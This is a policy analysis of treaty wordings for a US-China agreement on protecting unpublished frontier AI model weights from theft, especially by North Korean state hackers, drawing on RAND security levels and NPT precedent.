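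At SL3 a developer keeps the weights in a few central places, lets staff use them only through software that makes copying hard, and runs a programme to catch insiders. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. This works because a model's answers are far smaller than its weights. A connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second can carry roughly 25,000 word fragments every second, but a thief would need almost four months to copy one terabyte. The experts disagreed sharply about whether developers could accept such limits without harming legitimate use, and RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity far more than the levels below it.

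### What developers have promised so far

Nobody has replaced RAND's 2024 security levels for weights, though others have built on them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a parallel set for the research methods behind a model, which can leak through a conversation as easily as through a file. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft standard for SL5, which RAND considered impossible to reach in 2024. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI advised on the draft, and its goal is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The design keeps weights in isolated enclaves, inside a network with no outside connection. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help, which is a pressing question given North Korea's false job applicants.

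The "ASL-3" security standard in Anthropic's published policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers terrorist organisations, criminal hackers and employees. It covers government programmes only if they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", so it would not cover a patient intrusion by the Reconnaissance General Bureau planned for one company. Anthropic wrote that it expected to need stronger security against states later, and it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

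A treaty could set the higher standard without mentioning states at all. This clause and the two that follow later are only illustrations:

> Each Party shall ensure that developers within its jurisdiction take reasonable measures to protect frontier model weights against any attacker with 100 experienced specialists, a year and ten million dollars to spend on the theft.

The clause turns RAND's OC4 into treaty language and leaves each government to choose the measures. That freedom would help win China's agreement, because a Chinese negotiator would be unlikely to accept either RAND's levels or those of Thiergart and colleagues as written. RAND describes its levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and Thiergart and colleagues base theirs on American federal security rules, including those for rooms where intelligence officials handle secrets.

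Each side would still want to know whether the other's laboratories met the standard. A government can invite the International Atomic Energy Agency to send foreign specialists to review how it protects nuclear material, as the United States did in 2013 and China did in 2017. Specialists from third countries could review AI laboratories in the same way, so that neither side studied the other's defences.

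RAND warns that developers will find it much harder to keep their weights safe if their own country's intelligence services operate against domestic companies. A duty to guard weights does little to stop a government from taking a copy from its own industry, so an agreement also has to limit what governments give away.

### "Any recipient whatsoever"

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including China, from transferring nuclear weapons or control over them "to any recipient whatsoever". PIR Center (2025), a Russian institute, contrasts this wording with the American Atomic Energy Act, which prohibited transfer "to another country". The treaty's phrase also covers alliances, companies and individuals. According to Shaker's history of the negotiations (2016, first published in 1980), it even covers transfers between the nuclear-weapon states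 themselves and to a UN peacekeeping force.

Washington and Moscow arrived at this wording because they could not agree on a rule about American allies. In the mid-1960s the United States wanted to keep open the option of a NATO force whose members would jointly own and crew nuclear weapons. Moscow feared above all that West Germany would get a share in these weapons. It also objected to the existing arrangement, in which the United States kept warheads in allied countries and trained allied crews to use them.

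In private talks in 1966 and 1967, Washington gave up the joint force, which an American official said it had no intention of creating, and Moscow stopped insisting that the existing arrangements end. The two governments could then rule out a West German bomb without naming West Germany or NATO in the text.

The neutral phrase settled who could not receive the weapons, but the governments still disagreed about what counted as "transfer" and "control". *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2025) describes how the United States told Moscow in April 1967 that keeping warheads on allied soil was not a transfer, and that the treaty would no longer apply once the allies decided to go to war. The Soviet government neither accepted nor openly rejected this interpretation. The United States published it eight days after the treaty opened for signature, by which time 56 governments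 had signed.

In April 2015 Russia accused NATO of breaking Articles I and II of the NPT. Alberque quotes the accusation in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Ifri, 2017) and replies that the two superpowers wrote the text so that NATO's arrangements could continue. Hood disagrees. She finds that the only understanding all the negotiating governments shared was that the treaty applies in wartime. By 2023 Russia was sending its own warheads to Belarus, and Vladimir Putin defended this by saying that the Americans had done the same for decades.

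A version for weights might read:

> No Party shall transfer frontier model weights, or control over them, to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly, or allow anyone within its jurisdiction to do so.

The last part is necessary because governments own nuclear weapons, while companies own most frontier models. "Indirectly" would cover a sale through a broker. The clause would also bar a government from passing on weights that its own spies had stolen.

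China has accepted this kind of promise before. When it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it undertook not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, including North Korea, and the two countries remained allies. Article III of their 1961 treaty forbids either country to take part in measures directed against the other, but North Korea could hardly complain that a ban on transferring model weights to anyone was such a measure. China would give up the freedom to share its best models with Russia or Pakistan. In return, the United States could not share its own with Japan or Taiwan.

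The old argument about control would return, however, and a Chinese model running in a Russian datacentre could cause the same dispute as American warheads in Germany did. Developers run models in datacentres abroad, and a total ban on moving weights would end that business. Drafters could allow it as long as the developer kept control, but they would then have to define control in a building that somebody else owns. RAND's experts put much hope in confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts the weights only inside its own protected memory, so that the machine's operator can't read them. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial AI chips don't claim to protect them against physical attack, which the building's owner is well placed to attempt.

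Article I is also less neutral than its famous phrase suggests. Its second half forbids helping "any non-nuclear-weapon State" to build or acquire the weapons, so that ban depends on the recipient's status. An AI agreement that copied only the first half would not forbid a Chinese engineer from helping North Koreans run a model they had already stolen. The drafters would have to add a ban on assisting anyone who holds stolen weights.

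### Weights that anyone can download

Posting a model's weights online is, on a literal reading, a transfer to every recipient at once. The nuclear negotiators did not face this problem because states do not release warheads to the public. RAND excludes published models from its security levels because guarding one copy has no value once anyone can download the model.

As with the clauses based on status, Beijing would almost certainly insist on exempting published models. A developer could then escape the duty to guard its models by publishing them. American companies that keep their best models closed would have to pay for SL4 security, while Chinese competitors that publish theirs would not.

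Applying one test of capability to both duties would be more consistent, because a model so dangerous that its developer must guard it against an intelligence service is too dangerous to post online. The parties might, for example, test whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in banking software. They could set the threshold above every model already published, since nobody can recall those. But Chinese developers would reach it as their models improved, and Beijing would then have to choose between allowing open release and keeping the agreement.

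Drafters could soften that choice by making the ban on publishing models temporary. Publishing a model does less harm once software companies have repaired the flaws it is good at finding. The two governments would need to agree on when enough repairs were done, and Chinese developers would press for an early date. A delay would do little to reduce the harm from a model that helps people make pathogens, because defences against those take much longer to build.

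### Thieves who work from someone else's territory

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" committed with information technology. UN members endorsed this voluntary norm again in 2021. It applies whether the attackers are a private gang or another government's officers.

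The principle comes from a case that began in 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved that Albania laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held it responsible in 1949, reasoning that Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about them. The court said that controlling a territory doesn't by itself prove knowledge of what happens there. But it allowed foreign victims to rely more freely on inference, because they can't easily collect evidence in another country.

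Because of the word "knowingly", Chinese officials could answer a complaint about North Korean hackers in Shenyang by saying that nobody had told them, or that the men appeared to be ordinary IT workers. They could also say that the hackers were in Pyongyang and had taken over a Chinese server, or deny that copying a file is "internationally wrongful", since the law on spying is unsettled. Some of these answers may be true. The UN experts who explained the norm in 2021 accepted that no government can be expected to monitor everything on its networks.

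Those experts also said that the victim's government should notify the host, which should acknowledge the notice and take reasonable steps to end the activity. To make this easier, they added that acknowledging a notice doesn't mean agreeing with it, and that receiving one doesn't make the host responsible for the attack. After a notice, the host can no longer claim that it never heard of the problem, but it can still say that the evidence is poor.

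An AI agreement could reduce that room by requiring particular actions, whatever the host thinks of the accusation:

> A Party that receives notice that someone is using its territory to copy, store or run stolen frontier model weights shall acknowledge the notice within 24 hours, preserve the relevant records, stop any such activity it finds, and report its findings within ten days.

Under this clause, China would break its promise by failing to investigate, even if it never accepted that the suspects were North Korean. It also replaces "internationally wrongful acts" with a specific act, so the parties would not have to argue about the law of espionage.

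The procedure has drawbacks for the side that uses it. A convincing notice may reveal how the victim detected the intruder, and a hostile host could warn the thieves. The ten days also give the hackers enough time to send the file home and leave, though the preserved records might show where it went.

Washington would receive notices too, which would help Beijing present the duty as mutual. In June 2025 American investigators searched sites in 16 states that they suspected of being "laptop farms", where accomplices keep company laptops running so that North Korean workers overseas seem to be in the United States.

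### Whether the gap is then harmless

A defender of these duties can argue that the problem with "non-state actor" no longer matters. If every laboratory were secure against an OC4 attacker, the legal label for a North Korean officer would make little difference to whether he got the weights. RAND's grades support the argument because each includes all the abilities of the grades below it, so security that holds against a capable intelligence service should also hold against a terrorist group.

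The argument fails if the agreement sets the standard at SL3, which is likely if negotiators take Bessent's stated purpose literally. RAND puts terrorists and criminal gangs in OC3, so officials trying to keep models from non-state actors will choose SL3. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended protection against roughly the same attackers. The duty to guard models would then be worded neutrally but too weak against North Korea. To justify the extra cost of SL4, the two governments would have to tell their companies that they were worried about thieves who work for states.

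The duties also do little to discourage thieves from trying again. RAND's estimates of feasibility are for a single operation, and RAND notes that the combined chance of success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, for instance, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Better security makes each attempt slower and more expensive, and the United States could go on indicting and sanctioning hackers by itself. But the three duties wouldn't require China, which has by far the most economic influence over North Korea, to penalize it.

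A duty to guard the weights no longer helps once they have been stolen. RAND treats planning for the period after a theft as outside its subject, but the nuclear material convention covers it. Its parties must warn other governments that a theft may affect, and help to recover and return the material. Recovering a file would achieve little, though, because no inspector could confirm that Pyongyang had deleted every copy.

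A duty to delete copies would still be useful in the countries that signed. It could require cloud companies and websites that share models to remove stolen weights and refuse to run them. North Korea has few advanced chips, so it may need to rent computing power abroad to make full use of a stolen model. To comply, the companies would need a way to recognise slightly altered weights, and they would have to look at customers' files, which many customers would resist.

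Warning others quickly about a theft may be more useful than deletion, because banks and software companies could start repairing the flaws that the stolen model is good at finding. But the duty to guard models discourages such warnings. A government that reports a theft from one of its developers has to explain whether it enforced the standard, while North Korea, which promised nothing, does not. The sample clause requires "reasonable measures" partly so that a theft is not automatically a breach, which makes reporting one less risky.

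If investigators then traced the theft to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the United States would want China's help in responding. The three duties would require China to search its territory and stop its companies from helping the thieves. The two governments would have to agree that the theft was an act of the North Korean state before doing anything more, such as making a joint demand to Pyongyang or reducing trade.

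## The drafting options applied to six situations

Of the wordings compared here, only Bessent's phrase about non-state actors comes from the US or Chinese government. The situations are hypothetical, and the answers are analysis, not either government's position.

Assume that the United States and China are the only parties, and that the weights belong to a frontier model whose developer has not published them. Each wording gives the parties a different duty:

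- **Non-state only:** keep weights from non-state actors, in the sense of Resolution 1540.
- **Sanctioned state:** keep weights from any state whose nuclear or missile programmes the Security Council has prohibited.
- **Named list:** keep weights from the organisations in an annex, which here includes the Reconnaissance General Bureau by name.
- **Non-party:** keep weights from every state outside the agreement.
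- **Conduct-based:** prosecute or extradite anyone who copies weights without permission, or who knowingly obtains, uses or passes on a stolen copy.
- **Recipient-neutral:** make developers guard their weights, transfer weights to nobody, and stop thieves who work from the party's territory once another party gives notice of them.

In the table, a government is "careless" if it failed to take reasonable measures, which would put it in breach. The ally in situation 4 is China. Situation 5 repeats the broker's sale because UN sanctions matter most when China is the party that has to act.

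| Situation | Non-state only | Sanctioned state | Named list | Non-party | Conduct-based | Recipient-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A North Korean government unit copies weights from an American laboratory | Not covered | Covered; US in breach if careless | Covered; US if careless | Covered; US if careless | Covered; any party that shelters the thief | Covered; US if careless, China if it ignores a notice |
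| 2. The unit copies weights from a Chinese laboratory | Not covered | Covered; China if careless | Covered; China if careless | Covered; China if careless | Covered; any party that shelters the thief | Covered; China if careless, US if it ignores a notice |
| 3. A private broker in China sells stolen weights to Pyongyang | Only the broker's purchase; China if careless | Covered; China if careless | Covered if the buyer is listed; China if careless | Covered; China if careless | Covered; China if it doesn't prosecute | Covered; China if it allowed the sale |
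| 4. An allied government knowingly gives Pyongyang weights | Not covered | Covered; China | Covered if the recipient is listed; China | Covered; China | Only if the weights were stolen; China if it doesn't prosecute | Covered; China |
| 5. The broker sells after UN sanctions end, or while their validity is disputed | Same as 3 | Ended: not covered. Disputed: the parties disagree | Same as 3 | Same as 3 | Same as 3 | Same as 3 |
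| 6. American or Chinese intelligence copies the other country's weights | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered on a literal reading; the spying country if it exempts its officers | Victim if careless; perhaps the spying country |

### The less obvious answers

North Korea cannot breach the agreement because it has made no commitments under it. If its hackers steal model weights from an American laboratory, the United States is the government most likely to have breached it, by protecting the weights poorly.

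The theft from a Chinese laboratory has the same legal result but would be harder to discover. Washington might never hear of it, because Beijing would have to report both that its safeguards had failed and that its ally was the thief. Such a theft may also be unlikely for now, because almost all Chinese models are open source, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in their Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

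How the status-based clauses apply to the theft of American weights depends on where the stolen copy goes. The sample clauses for sanctioned states and named lists protect weights "within" a party's jurisdiction. Suppose North Korean hackers in Shenyang store the American weights on a Chinese server before sending them home. Washington would say the copy was then within China's jurisdiction and China had to stop it from leaving. Beijing would say the phrase covered only Chinese developers' weights. Adding the words "including stolen copies" would settle this.

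The non-state wording covers the private broker who buys the weights but not the government hackers who steal them. China would be in breach for letting the broker obtain a frontier model. The broker's sale to Pyongyang does most of the damage, but it would break no rule because the buyer is a government.

If a Chinese developer willingly supplied its own model and the Chinese government gave it to North Korea, the conduct-based wording would not apply, because nobody would have committed the crime of copying a model without permission. Russia is not a party, so it could give North Korea a model without breaking any of the six promises, though it might first need to get one from China. The non-party and recipient-neutral wordings would forbid China to supply Russia. The sanctioned-state and named-list wordings would allow it unless China had reason to expect that Russia would pass the model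 on.

The dispute over sanctions is the least hypothetical of the six situations, because the Security Council is already divided over sanctions on Iran. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have renewed a panel of experts to monitor the restored UN sanctions. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), Britain's ambassador insisted that the sanctions still bound every UN member, while Russia said the draft had no legal basis. The Council's Iran committee had gone more than eight months without a chair and could do no work.

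Russia has also kept campaigning against the sanctions on North Korea. A week after the Iran vote, Vedomosti's *МИД РФ* (2026) reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Andrei Rudenko had called for revising the open-ended measures, which he described as inhumane. Washington can veto any resolution that lifts them, so a dispute about their validity is more likely than a formal end. China has not made such an argument about North Korea. If it did, it could say that its duty to stop the broker had lapsed.

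Espionage between the parties produces the most awkward results. The sample criminal clause applies to "any person, whether or not acting for a State", so a government that exempted its own intelligence officers would breach it. Both governments would probably keep the exemptions anyway and say that legal defences are a matter for national law.

The recipient-neutral wording doesn't forbid a government agency from copying a rival's weights, because taking a file is not transferring it. But the sample clause requiring parties to act on notices applies when "someone" is storing stolen weights on a party's territory. Washington could send Beijing a notice about a server belonging to China's Ministry of State Security, and on a literal reading China would have to shut it down. Neither government would sign the clause without an exception for its own agencies.

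An agency might also claim that it was checking compliance. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets parties verify one another's conduct through "national technical means", a country's own intelligence methods, which it says include cyber capabilities. Parties promise not to interfere with these methods when they are consistent with international law. The draft doesn't mention copying weights, but an intruder could argue that only the weights could show how capable a rival's model was.

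### What each government would concede

China would give up least under the non-state wording, and a duty to guard its own laboratories would cost it mainly money. The sanctioned-state wording would extend sanctions that China has already voted for. The conduct-based wording could oblige Chinese police to arrest North Koreans, and the named list would require China to name its ally's intelligence service in an annex.

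How much Beijing would lose by restricting transfers depends largely on the exemption for published models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how China promotes its models abroad. In July 2026 the chair's statement from China's World AI Conference endorsed international open-source cooperation and recorded an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Without the exemption, Beijing would have to refuse weights to members of an organisation it was founding. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure over open models as an indirect attempt to hold back its AI industry.

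The wordings that cause problems for Washington are those that affect its allies. The administration's AI Action Plan supports "full-stack" exports to allies, in which chips, models and software are sold together. If such a package puts closed weights on machines that an ally controls, the recipient-neutral wording forbids it, and so does the non-party wording unless the ally has joined the agreement.

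In June 2026 the US government showed how much it values choosing who can use AI models when it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Two weeks later a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for the more specialised model.

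A ban on transferring weights to anyone would rule out such exceptions only where the weights moved, so it wouldn't affect online customers. Foreign employees are harder to classify. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. If the parties read "transfer" in the same way, letting a British engineer handle weights at a Californian laboratory could put the United States in breach of the non-party wording. The parties would need to specify that access by a developer's own staff is not a transfer.

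Under the named list, Washington would have to share control with Beijing over who is on it. Under the conduct-based wording, it would have to either leave out distillation or argue about it for years. The sanctioned-state wording would require little of Washington beyond accepting the Council's findings in place of its own. The non-state wording leaves out North Korea's government hackers, which is the only reason it seems to require no concessions.

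### What an accuser would have to prove

Under the non-state wording, an accuser has to show that the thief was not working for a government. American investigators usually try to show that North Korean hackers do work for their government. If the FBI blamed North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau for a theft, it would give China the argument that the agreement didn't apply.

The three wordings based on status require evidence of where the weights ended up. The UN no longer has a panel to look for such evidence on North Korea, and the Security Council now faces the same problem with Iran. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* mentions a possible substitute, a monitoring team of Western governments like the one that replaced the North Korea panel. China could reject that team's findings too.

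Under the conduct-based wording, a prosecutor needs the file of model weights and proof of what the suspect knew. A recovered file can be good evidence because the developer can compare it with the original weights, and a stolen copy remains very close to them even if the thief has trained it a little further. Investigators are much more likely to recover such a file from a broker's computer in China than from a server in Pyongyang.

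To show that a developer failed its duty to guard weights, the accuser needs the developer's own security records, which a foreign government can't normally see. Failure to answer a notice is much easier to prove, since the accuser only has to produce a dated message and show that no adequate reply came. The draft by Scher and colleagues similarly requires a party to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. But the body that decides whether a violation occurred works by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block a finding against itself.

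### How the wordings age

The named list starts to go out of date as soon as North Korea reorganises its hackers, and China must agree to each correction. The sanctioned-state wording depends on the Security Council, whose members can no longer agree on chairs for some of its committees.

Wording that restricts only non-parties stops applying to a country once it joins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a better test in a "Secure Chips Agreement". Parties would restrict exports of large quantities of advanced chips to any state that an international agency had not found to be complying with its safeguards, so a country would have to pass inspection as well as sign. Applied to model weights, this test would keep North Korea from gaining lawful access just by signing, but inspectors could check only how it guarded the models it declared, not whether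 its hackers had stopped stealing.

Under the conduct-based wording, the forbidden acts will stay the same for years, but any computing threshold in the definition of protected weights will need regular revision.

The duty to guard weights could remain suitable for unusually long if the text, like the sample clause, describes the attacker rather than the safeguards. As AI tools let a hacking team of the same size do more, developers have to improve their defences without any amendment, but they may not manage it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says corporate security is unlikely to withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Governments might then have to help protect the laboratories, or accept that "reasonable measures" will sometimes fail.

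### A layered text

Since the wordings fail in different situations, drafters could combine them. The following text is only an illustration, and neither government has proposed or endorsed it. "Weights" means the unpublished weights of a frontier model.

> 1. Each Party shall ensure that developers within its jurisdiction take reasonable measures to guard weights against the attackers described in Annex A, whoever those attackers work for.
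>
> 2. A Party notified that anyone other than its own government is using its territory to copy, store, run or sell stolen weights shall investigate, stop any such activity it finds, and report within ten days.
>
> 3. Each Party shall make it a crime for any person to obtain, use or pass on weights they know to be stolen.
>
> 4. A government that holds stolen weights, however it obtained them, shall not pass them to anyone outside that government.
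>
> 5. No Party shall supply weights, or allow anyone within its jurisdiction to supply them, to a person or body whose assets the Security Council has frozen under the resolutions listed in Annex B. This duty continues even if the Council later changes those resolutions.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 apply regardless of who the thief is. Several published proposals resemble paragraph 1. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists weight security that outsiders can verify as one measure. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to secure weights, though they define the threat as "rogue actors".

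Paragraphs 3 and 4 deal with weights that someone has already stolen. The closest published equivalent is Paul Triolo's suggested red lines for the US-China dialogue, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, which include "model theft, and third-party/non-state actor use". He suggested them for managing crises and didn't draft a clause. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* similarly says that a state that had stolen research secrets could still keep them from spreading further.

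Each government would probably exempt its own intelligence officers from paragraph 3, as its hacking laws already do. That exemption wouldn't protect a North Korean officer arrested in China, because Chinese law would exempt only China's agents. Under paragraph 4, the NSA could study a stolen Chinese model but couldn't share it with British colleagues, and a Chinese agency couldn't give a stolen American model to a company in Hangzhou. The ban on giving stolen models to companies goes further than the 2015 promise on commercial theft, because nobody would have to prove why the agency took the weights.

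Paragraph 5 is needed because the other paragraphs don't restrict a model that a government holds lawfully. It borrows the idea in Article 6(1) of the Arms Trade Treaty and would cover the Reconnaissance General Bureau without naming it. It also settles, at least between these two governments, whether weights fall under the existing asset freeze. The text doesn't ban transfers to "any recipient whatsoever" because neither government is likely to stop supplying its partners.

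Many experts would consider even this too ambitious. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the dialogue should aim for what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each government does what it already thinks wise without waiting for the other, rather than a binding treaty or even shared norms. Kyle Chan, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Paragraph 1 could still work as parallel action, because each country benefits from securing its own laboratories whatever the other does. Paragraphs 2 and 4 are worth little to either government unless both accept them.

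### What the layered text would still miss

The main gap is the theft that prompted the question, in which hackers in Pyongyang break into an American laboratory through servers in a third country. Only paragraph 1 protects against this. If the hackers succeed even though the developer took reasonable measures, nobody has broken the agreement, and China owes the United States no help against North Korea.

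The same is true of a theft from a Chinese laboratory, and the text doesn't require Beijing to tell anyone. The two governments could reduce this problem through the AI incident channel they announced in September. Stephen Wu, who runs the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked in The Straits Times whether the channel's definition of an incident would include a stolen model. If so, Beijing could report that weights were missing without saying who had taken them.

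The broker is the easiest person to reach while he stays in China, where paragraphs 2, 3 and 5 all apply to him. He could avoid them by moving to a country outside the agreement.

China could still supply models to North Korea in several ways without breaching the agreement. It could give a lawfully held model to a North Korean university that isn't on the UN list and isn't acting for a listed body, although Resolution 2321 might separately forbid the cooperation. It could also give the model to Russia, which could pass it on, or a Chinese developer could publish it. Drafters could close the first route by adding every North Korean state body to Annex B, but the annex would then name North Korea.

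If the Security Council lifted its sanctions, the last sentence of paragraph 5 would keep the duty in force. China has good reason to reject that sentence, because it would be restricting an ally no longer under UN sanctions. Without the sentence, China could lawfully supply its own models to the Reconnaissance General Bureau as soon as the asset freeze ended. The rules on guarding weights and on stolen copies would still apply.

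American and Chinese spies could go on copying each other's weights, since the text restricts only what happens to the copies. This omission is deliberate, and probably necessary to get either government to sign. But it creates a new risk, because every agency that holds a rival's model is another place North Korea could steal it from. Paragraph 1 binds only developers, so drafters would have to extend it to government agencies that keep weights.

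Finally, the text does not stop North Korea from using weights it already has, except on machines it rents in the two parties' territory. Washington can address part of this gap alone. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese customers' use of advanced chips in overseas datacentres, and the department could press the same datacentres to look for North Korean customers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests making models that run only on specific hardware, so that a thief with the weights but not the machines would have trouble using them. Annex A could require this for the most dangerous models if developers can make it work.
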